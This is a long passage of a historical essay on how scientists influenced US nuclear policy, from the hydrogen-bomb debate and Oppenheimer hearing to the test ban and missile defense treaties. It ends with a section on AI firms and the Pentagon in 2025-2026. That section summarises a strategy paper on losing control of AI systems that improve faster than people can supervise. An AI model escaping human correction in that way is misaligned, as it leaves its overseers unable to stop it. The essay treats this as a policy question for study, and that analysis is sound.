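McMahon's best point was that the advisers who opposed the Super contradicted themselves. They called it a wholly new kind of horror, but also doubted its military value and said that existing bombs could retaliate just as well. If it did no more than those bombs, he argued, they had no reason to object to it in particular. By his figures, it would take 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He also saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage,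 and cited the wartime fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

The scientists could answer the charge of contradiction, since a far more destructive weapon is not necessarily more useful. McMahon conceded that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and that by the critics' count the Soviet Union had few other targets big enough to need a Super. The moral comparison was harder to answer, because several committee members had supported using the atomic bomb on a city and now relied on a stockpile of such bombs.

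McMahon also objected to the proposed pledge. The United States had insisted on strict international controls for three years, and the scientists who had helped design them now seemed willing to trust a promise. He noted that some of those who had correctly warned of an early Soviet atomic bomb were now saying a Soviet Super might be a decade away.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued from the simpler principle that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". He did not think that a "government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also quoted a June 1945 report in which the Scientific Panel, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, recommended studying thermonuclear reactions because they might increase a bomb's power a thousandfold. Strauss was right that the committee's members had not presented the subject as one to avoid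 in 1945, though they could reply that they had since thought about it more.

### Truman's decision

On 9 November Lilienthal sent Truman the Commission's views (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official account of the Manhattan Project, recommended against developing the bomb "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controls, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. The official advisers therefore opposed an immediate program by eight votes to none in the committee and three to two in the Commission.

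Truman did not accept this as final. He asked the Secretaries of State and Defense, Dean Acheson and Louis Johnson, to study the question with Lilienthal. From October to the end of January, the committee's opponents had several advantages:

- They went around the official channels. On 5 October, before the committee had even met, Strauss had lunch with the secretary of the National Security Council, who found that Truman seemed to know nothing of the Super and wanted Strauss to bring him the issue quickly. Teller met McMahon in Washington on 2 November, although the committee's secretary had advised against it.
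- The committee's members kept quiet. Fermi would not even tell Teller what they had recommended. The committee had asked for enough declassification to explain its position to the public, but it never got it.
- The committee could not answer its critics. The Joint Chiefs wrote a rebuttal of its views in January. Lilienthal asked to show it to Oppenheimer, but Truman ruled that it was confidential advice to the President.

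The secret got out anyway when Senator Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the War Department's bill in 1945, mentioned the Super on television while scolding scientists for leaking secrets. By late January newspapers were covering the dispute, and Harold Urey publicly supported the bomb, although he had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes in 1945 and had campaigned for international control.

On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal took their recommendation to Truman. Lilienthal began to explain his objection, which by then was less to the Super than to relying on weapons of mass destruction without a proper review of policy. Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible without Senator Johnson's remark, but that he now had no choice. The meeting lasted less than ten minutes. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) directed the Commission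 "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

This was less than McMahon wanted. Even the Joint Chiefs had seen no need for a "crash" program, and the order at first was to find out whether the weapon would work. But Secretary Johnson had removed a clause that would have postponed any decision on production, and in March Truman made the program a matter of the highest urgency. According to the State Department's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Truman had also told the Commission to set the program's scale jointly with the Defense Department, which gave the civilians less control than before.

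Lilienthal did get a review of policy, although Acheson's draft excluded the Commission's chairman from it. That spring, the review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which argued for a large military build-up.

Much of the pressure for the hydrogen bomb came from civilians. Strauss, McMahon and Secretary Johnson pushed harder for it than General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had told the scientists in October that its main advantage would be psychological. The campaigners of 1946 had worked to keep generals away from the atomic program, but civilian control did not restrain civilians who wanted bigger weapons.

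### Three schools of scientists

"Insiders" and "campaigners" are poor labels for this dispute, since Oppenheimer and Lawrence were both insiders. The political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted the scientists by what they believed instead. His 1962 book is the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an essay by its president, Charles Ferguson. Gilpin identified three schools:

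- The **control** school descended from the Franck Report and put international agreement first. Philip Morrison and the chemist Linus Pauling belonged to it.
- The **finite containment** school accepted that the United States needed atomic weapons to contain the Soviet Union, but thought there could be enough of them. Oppenheimer and most of his committee held this view.
- The **infinite containment** school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought real control was possible only in a completely open world. Until the political conflict ended, the arms race would continue and the United States had to stay ahead.

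Finite containment explains the parts of the October report that seem to conflict. Its supporters could ask for more plutonium and battlefield weapons and still reject the Super, because they thought the former would be enough. Oppenheimer had moved toward this position by September 1947, when he told the National War College that the basis for international control was disappearing. He still called the control proposals sound, and Ferguson notes there was no sharp line between the control and finite containment schools.

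The division also helps explain which advice the government followed. The government expanded production, built battlefield weapons in large numbers and constructed the new reactors. The advisers succeeded when they asked for more weapons, which other powerful people also wanted, but not when they asked for restraint.

### Whether the advice was sound

The committee's forecast of the American effort was excellent. The United States tested a full-scale thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, three years after the report. The device used a better design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found early in 1951. The original Super, which the committee had doubted, would probably have failed.

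The committee judged the Soviet Union less well. It thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but they tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and a full one in 1955. The committee also hoped to influence them by example, but that seems unlikely to have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design those bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

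But the committee had also argued that the United States would be safe without the Super, and that argument has held up better. By 1953 the country had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and had tested a purely fission bomb with a yield of about 500,000 tons of TNT. York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. His judgment carries weight because he was the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, which Teller helped to found. Truman could probably have waited a year or two, or tried Fermi and Rabi's pledge, at little military risk, though it is much less likely that waiting would have prevented the hydrogen bomb.

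Hewlett and Duncan make a different criticism, that the scientists gave up their protection as technical advisers by opposing the Super on moral grounds. McMahon did say they had gone beyond their competence. But the Commission had asked for their views on use, and a report limited to technical doubts would have lost its force as soon as Teller and Ulam resolved them.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

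When Lilienthal told the committee's members about Truman's decision, some wanted to resign. He urged them not to leave so quickly that it would look like a protest. Oppenheimer stayed until 1952, and his advice later became evidence against him.

In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. On 23 December Nichols, now the Commission's general manager, sent him the formal charges. Most of them concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and early 1940s, and a false story he had told Army security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The government already knew nearly all of this when the Commission cleared him in 1947.

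In the last charge, which was newer, Nichols accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and discouraging other scientists from working on it.

A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The board's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the October report to make Oppenheimer look evasive. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer first said the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. Robb reminded him of the annex he had signed, which said the bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer had to agree that it opposed the whole program. Robb also questioned his claim that the committee had been unanimous, since Seaborg had leaned toward supporting the program in his letter. Nobody established whether Oppenheimer had shown the letter to his colleagues.

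*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) prints testimony from many of the people involved in the 1949 debate. Gordon Dean had disagreed with the committee about the bomb, but called Oppenheimer a man of "complete integrity". Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". Teller said he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better.

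The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, with Ward Evans, a chemist, dissenting. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, but Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan wrote that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role.

On 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire, the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Strauss, who had opposed him in 1949, was now its chairman. The majority said it did not hold Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb against him, and relied on his associations and "defects" in his character. It may have been sincere, but it also had a practical reason to say this, because few scientists would advise a government that punished unwelcome advice. Smyth, who had voted against the Super in 1949, dissented.

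The procedure was unfair. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Strauss, and Robb used secret files that the defense could not see. On 16 December 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Commission's decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules, and that the case had less to do with protecting secrets than with discrediting Oppenheimer in debates over weapons policy.

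Opposing the hydrogen bomb was not enough to ruin an adviser. Rabi, who had called it evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, and Eisenhower made Conant his representative in West Germany. Unlike them, Oppenheimer had a past that his enemies could use, and he had made an enemy of Strauss.

### What the campaigners suffered

Edward Condon had come under attack much earlier. He had advised McMahon's committee in 1945 and 1946 and then directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted for Communists, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, had opposed civilian control of atomic energy. The accusations mostly concerned people Condon knew and a society for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union.

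A Commerce Department loyalty board had just cleared Condon, and the Commission also cleared him that July. Truman refused to give Congress Condon's loyalty file and appeared beside him at a scientific meeting. Condon kept his post until 1951, when he became director of research at the glass company Corning. But in October 1954, less than four months after the Oppenheimer decision, the Secretary of the Navy suspended a clearance that Condon had just regained. Condon gave up trying to get it back and left his job at Corning.

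Condon's and Oppenheimer's cases were more alike than their strategies. Both men had been cleared in earlier reviews of much the same evidence, and new officials reopened the question. Condon, the campaigner, came under attack six years sooner, but he could defend himself in public and had the President's support. He lost more jobs than Oppenheimer, who went on directing the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. But Oppenheimer lost more of his influence, because almost all of it had depended on access to secrets.

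Less famous scientists had fewer defenses. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all federal employees, and the Atomic Energy Act already required the FBI to investigate anyone who needed Restricted Data. A junior chemist who lost a clearance usually lost the job too, and might never learn who the accuser was. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying. Von Hippel writes that nuclear scientists who favored arms control agreements then came under heavy surveillance. The FBI's files on the Federation also grew.

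University scientists were somewhat safer, because many could work without a security clearance. A Senate subcommittee questioned Morrison in 1953 about his Communist past, and Cornell kept him but pressed him to limit his political activity. The State Department refused Pauling a passport in 1952, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee asked him whether Communists had helped with his petition against nuclear testing. Unlike an adviser's work, Pauling's campaign did not depend on access to secrets that the government could withdraw.

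## Inside advice and outside pressure together: the test ban and missile defense

Pauling's petition was part of a much larger campaign against nuclear testing, and the campaigners got a treaty in 1963. Opponents of missile defense got a treaty in 1972. On both issues, some scientists advised the government, others tried to persuade the public, and a few did both. Gronlund cites these two cases as the clearest evidence that scientists can change nuclear policy.

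### Fallout

The American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, code-named Bravo, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman and contaminated an inhabited atoll. According to von Hippel, about half the radioactivity from such large tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world. The fallout included strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it does calcium. The historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk by 1959. People in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth for testing, and the strontium in them was easy to measure.

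The campaigners of 1946 had asked people to imagine a future war, but the scientists who later opposed nuclear testing could point to radioactive fallout already in milk. Pauling's 1957 appeal for an end to testing gathered 2,000 American scientists' names in two weeks, by Gronlund's account, and 11,000 from around the world within a few months. Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, calculated that the United States was greatly understating how much radioactivity its tests released.

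The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone, although its own studies raised doubts. The campaigners were closer to the truth. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths.

Eisenhower was sympathetic to a halt in nuclear testing, partly because it would help the country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May 1954. But Strauss and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing, and for four years Eisenhower did not overrule them.

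### The science advisers and the detection problem

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later Eisenhower moved an existing panel of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of MIT, became its chairman and Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. Bethe and Rabi used their positions as advisers to argue for a test ban.

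The committee's most useful work was on detecting cheating. Officials who opposed a ban could argue that the Soviet Union would test in secret, and scientists could not rebut that with a petition. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect explosions from air samples, sound waves, and seismic and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. Still, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and all three nuclear powers had stopped by the end of the year.

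Technical arguments also helped critics of the test ban. New American data soon suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling small explosions from earthquakes. The data were wrong, but they held up the talks, and the critics worked out elaborate ways a country might hide a test.

The dispute then narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. American officials first wanted 20 and came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have taken five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled in a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that most of those involved never expected to carry out even one. He thought inspections were mainly meant to stop opponents at home from claiming that the Russians were cheating undetected. If he was right, better seismology would not have brought the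 two sides to agree on a number.

In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and Kennedy had to decide whether to resume American tests in the atmosphere. Wiesner advised him not to, because the country could build any essential weapon in the planned tests without testing it. Pauling urged the same thing from outside the government. In a letter of January 1962, reproduced in the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, he argued that the United States still had a great lead. Kennedy was inclined to agree with both men, but he went ahead with the tests that spring. Wiesner thought the reasons were more political than technical, with the military, the weapons laboratories, Congress and the newspapers all pressing for tests.

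Sakharov did no better in Moscow. When he told Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned Soviet tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

### What Pugwash added

Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell started the Pugwash conferences in 1957 so that scientists from both blocs could talk as individuals rather than as delegates. Gronlund credits the meetings with laying the groundwork for the test ban. The meetings probably helped people get to know each other, but the decisive technical exchange on detection took place at Geneva, between experts sent by governments.

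Khrushchev wasn't inclined to trust foreign scientists. After one round of talks failed, he told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favored inspection worked for governments that wanted to get spies into the Soviet Union. There is a better case that Pugwash influenced the later argument over missile defense.

### Cuba and the treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed how both leaders saw the risks. Wiesner thought it "set the stage" for a treaty, because a little cheating seemed much less dangerous than the war they had just avoided.

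It also gave an unusual role to Norman Cousins, co-chair of the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned against testing. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* describes how he met Kennedy that November, before visiting Khrushchev on the Pope's behalf, and offered to carry a message. Cousins, who had made his name as a public campaigner, became a private go-between for the two leaders.

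In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Within weeks negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Fallout was only one reason for the ban. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program. The Soviet government worried about West Germany getting the bomb.

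Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the treaty. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, treats it as the high point of the elite physicists' influence and gives Wiesner a key role in its ratification. Wiesner himself, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, credited Pauling, SANE and Women Strike for Peace with persuading Kennedy, not the "arms controllers inside government". He had no obvious reason to give away credit he could have claimed. He remembered women marching outside the White House every morning, and Kennedy telling him, "Your ladies are out there again." He also remembered telling Kennedy on a wet day that rain washed fallout out of the air. Kennedy looked out of the window, asked whether it was coming down out there, and said nothing for a long time.

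Persuading Kennedy wasn't enough, because Khrushchev also had to agree. The United States had proposed a ban covering the same three environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had rejected it each time. He changed his mind in the late spring of 1963, and American protesters and advisers deserve little of the credit.

Underground testing remained legal as long as the debris stayed inside the country, and it became routine. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on the condition that testing continue and that the government improve its monitoring of other countries. An essay in The New York Review of Books later called the result "a bonanza for the military", because the laboratories learned to do underground nearly everything they had done in the open. Wiesner largely agreed, regarding the treaty as a public health success that had done nothing to stop the arms race. He said this had been a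 real sadness for Kennedy. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

After the agreement, Kennedy toured the country and found far more enthusiasm for it than he had expected. Wiesner had the impression that Kennedy would have fought harder for a complete ban if he had known about this support earlier. The campaign had evidently convinced Kennedy that voters feared fallout, but not that they would back him against the weapons laboratories.

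### Ten years of the same advice

The argument over antiballistic missiles, interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads, began inside the government. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, follows it through four presidencies. In November 1957 the Army proposed a system costing $6.7 billion. Eisenhower consulted his new science advisers and refused to deploy it. Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 campaign, but after taking office he heard the same advice and also refused.

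In 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, tried to hold Johnson to the same position. He brought in every man who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research. All of them except the current director, John Foster, advised Johnson against deployment. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defense an election issue. Four days later McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system that would supposedly protect the country against China.

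McNamara told the public that the scientists opposed a heavy system against the Soviet Union. He did not mention that nearly all of them opposed the light one as well.

The advice on missile defense had hardly changed in ten years, so it cannot explain why Eisenhower and Kennedy refused to deploy a system and Johnson gave in to pressure to deploy one. The first two had the political freedom to follow the advice, which Johnson thought he lacked because he faced an unpopular war and an upcoming election.

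### Bombs in the suburbs

After losing the argument inside the government, some of the advisers went public. Bethe got the Defense Department's permission to use material that had been classified, and in March 1968 he and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the system. Their article gave other scientists arguments to use, and the public paid attention because of where the Army was considering putting the missiles. Eight of the first ten areas it chose to survey for bases were near big cities, although Sentinel's main interceptor, which carried a hydrogen warhead, had a range of some 400 miles and did not need to be there.

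*Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, describes how a few people drew public attention to the proposed missile sites. Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, worked out the proposed sites in several cities by writing to local newspapers and officials, and his congressman put the findings in the Congressional Record. Near Chicago, the physicist John Erskine of the Argonne National Laboratory read about a planned base in his community paper. He and his colleagues studied the subject for two weeks before calling reporters. The story ran in Chicago under two-inch headlines on the morning of 15 November 1968.

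At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people raised their hands against the base. The Army moved the site to Libertyville, and Foster and a general flew in to defend it. The general said, "There cannot be an accidental nuclear explosion." The physicists quoted the government's own weapons handbook, which said there was always a possibility of one, and handed out maps of the sixty square miles an explosion would flatten.

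Most of these physicists thought the arms race was a much greater danger than an accident. One of them, David Inglis, spoke of using the risk of an accident to "wake people up". Primack and von Hippel defend this on the grounds that the risk was real, if remote, and that the people who had to live with it deserved a say. That is fair, but the tactic had a predictable weakness, because people who object to where a missile is can be satisfied by moving it. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the missiles away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and assigned it to protect American missile bases.

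### Congress and the treaty of 1972

The protests had by then made missile defense a national issue, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings at which former advisers, including Bethe, Killian and York, testified against it. They had no veto, but they knew how the advisory system worked, which made it hard for officials to use scientific advice as a cover for their decisions. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outsider he had talked to. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport for about half an hour, and that he thought Nixon's decision unwise. It also emerged that the administration had consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee three days after Nixon announced the decision.

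In 1970 Foster told the senators that a panel that included skeptics had found that the equipment would do the job. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote that the panel had not found this. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense however one looked at it.

The Senate approved the first two missile defense sites in 1969 only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie. The next year the Armed Services Committee refused to approve four more sites meant for defense against China. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a limit of two sites each, and in 1974 they lowered it to one site with 100 interceptors.

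Private meetings with Soviet scientists seem to have mattered in the case of missile defense. In the 1960s Soviet scientists argued that the interceptors around Moscow were harmless because they were purely defensive. At Pugwash, and in a smaller group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty ran with Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Americans argued that defenses would push the other side to build more missiles. In a report he drafted later, Millionshchikov credited the treaty limiting missile defenses partly to these talks. He was praising his own work, but the Soviet position did move toward the American view.

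The treaty did not stop offensive forces from growing. The Pentagon had already used the Moscow system to justify putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Both countries were on their way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles.

### Vietnam and the advisers' loyalties

Bridger's history helps explain why insiders kept quiet in 1949 but were willing to testify in public by 1969. The Manhattan Project generation mostly trusted the government and treated the ethics of weapons work as a matter of individual conscience. Many of them liked McNamara because he wanted alternatives to massive nuclear retaliation. But his preference for flexible, limited force also led to Vietnam, and they ended up helping with that war too.

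George Kistiakowsky, a Los Alamos veteran who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed the Vietnam War but worked on an "electronic barrier" to stop North Vietnamese troops from entering the South. He hoped it would calm the fighting. Military leaders used the research to intensify it instead, and he resigned quietly. Younger scientists were less patient. They asked whether universities should take military money at all, and they saw the advisers as naive or complicit.

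After several advisers openly opposed Nixon on missile defense and on a supersonic airliner, he dismantled the advisory system that Eisenhower had built. Bridger finds that the weaker arrangements that replaced it drew more heavily on people from military and industrial work, whom officials often expected to approve decisions already made. It was therefore hard for scientists to combine inside advice with public pressure again, because going public had lost them the access that made their testimony valuable.

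### Wilson's objection

The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the advisers were ever independent. He summarizes his book *Strange Stability* in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). Arms control experts promoted "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would be tempted to strike first because each could always retaliate. Wilson argues that they used the idea flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many of them represented weapons contractors and other military institutions, and he says they "always argued for" more research and development. They dismissed as utopian the idea of disarmament, which would have threatened that work.

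Wilson's earlier dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), is somewhat gentler. It shows the same experts rallying with local residents and criticizing policy before Congress while they used their connections to the White House.

Bethe and Garwin are the most awkward example. In *Strange Stability*, an essay on Wilson's book, Matias (2026) reports Wilson's finding that their famous article began as a draft supporting the weapon, that the magazine's editors turned it against the weapon, and that both men then had contracts with weapons makers. Primack and von Hippel instead say that Bethe had long opposed deployment as an adviser and that the article grew out of a critical talk he gave in June 1967. Both accounts could be partly true if the draft allowed for some limited defense, as a few of the Argonne physicists also did.

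The two treaties fit Wilson's argument fairly well. One left underground testing legal and the other allowed research on missile defense, so the laboratories kept their work. The panel that Foster misrepresented had also concluded that someone could devise a better system for defending missile bases. But his "always" is too strong. Wiesner opposed the 1962 tests and tried to hold the American missile force to 400 when McNamara settled on 1,000. He and his colleagues also wanted a complete test ban, which would have hurt the weapons laboratories more than anyone. An adviser who takes a contractor's money can still be right about whether an interceptor will work.

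### Was it the scientists or the presidents?

When a president follows advice he already agrees with, that is weak evidence that his advisers influenced him. Better evidence for the combined strategy would be a case in which a president wanted something else, faced pressure and expert criticism, and then gave way, with some record showing that they were the reason. It would also help to have cases in which each strategy failed by itself.

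Missile defense comes close to meeting this standard. Inside advice alone failed in 1967. Local protest got the missiles moved, but the program survived. The Nixon administration then kept asking for more sites. Congress kept cutting them back, and the scientists' criticisms were central at its hearings. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, later testified that he accepted the 1972 limits because he had concluded that Congress would never fund the full system.

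Some senators voted for Safeguard as a bargaining chip, which suggests the administration might have traded it away even without the scientists' opposition. Residents around Boston organized with little early help from scientists, so part of the revolt would have happened without them.

The evidence is weaker for the test ban. Kennedy already wanted a treaty, and the two strategies together had failed to stop him from testing in 1962. Good evidence that they succeeded in 1963 would be a record from that spring of Kennedy or wavering senators giving the protests as a reason to settle for a partial ban. Wiesner's later tribute to the campaigners comes closest. But Kennedy's own wishes don't explain the outcome either, because he wanted to ban all tests. The treaty banned the tests that put strontium in milk but let the laboratories continue testing underground.

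## How AI researchers and companies have dealt with security officials in 2025 and 2026

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, and several sell those systems to the American military, so their leaders and staff have often approached security officials as suppliers as well as advisers. In 2025 and 2026 they signed testing agreements and defense contracts, wrote strategy papers for officials, petitioned the government and, in one case, sued it.

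### Loss of control as a threat to national security

Many AI researchers worry about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the military contractor Scale AI, tried to explain why a defense official should worry about it too.

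*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argued mostly from rivalry between states. Once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they may improve faster than people can supervise. A country that started this process and kept control of it might be able to dominate its rivals. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project either way, by spying, cyberattack or, in the last resort, bombing data centers. Governments that expected this would hesitate to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AI because they thought it would provoke such sabotage. They also wanted governments to track advanced chips and guard AI models from theft, much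 as they guard nuclear material.

The argument is well designed for its audience, because an official who thinks loss of control is far-fetched still has to worry about a rival who succeeds. But it also lets the official accept the advice on chips and foreign competition and ignore the part about losing control. This kind of deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is doing, and a change in how a laboratory trains its models is much harder to see from outside than a missile silo.

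### Testing agreements, commissions and contracts

Testing has been the least controversial way of working inside. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued the testing. That September, OpenAI reported that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

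Under the agreements, the company gets expert testers and the government sees new models early. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center can't stop a release.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four people from the technology industry as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Their role was to advise on adopting new technology, which gave them access to the Army but no particular say over AI safety.

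Contracts tied companies to the military much more closely, and Anthropic went further than most. American intelligence and defense agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how officials came to trust the company and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

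Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented all this as a matter of conviction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the "Department of War.") The relationship collapsed soon after he published the statement.

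### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

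In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform of AI tools for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism" in a heading in his memorandum.

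From December to early March, Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. He had a different reason for each prohibition:

- **Surveillance.** AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not settle the matter.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could be very grave.

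The first reason is about what officials might do with a system that works as intended, and the second is about a system that makes errors, so neither is quite about loss of control. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's objection was about who decides how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the argument better than most officials did. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but it can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, only people accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

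Anthropic could answer that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that a condition in a contract is not a veto. But Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. If that is accurate, a military official understandably took this as a demand for approval rights, even though Anthropic was offering to be more flexible.

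### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Then he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is essential.

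Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

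The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so it didn't affect the vast majority of customers. CGTN (2026) reported that the government had never before publicly given an American company this label.

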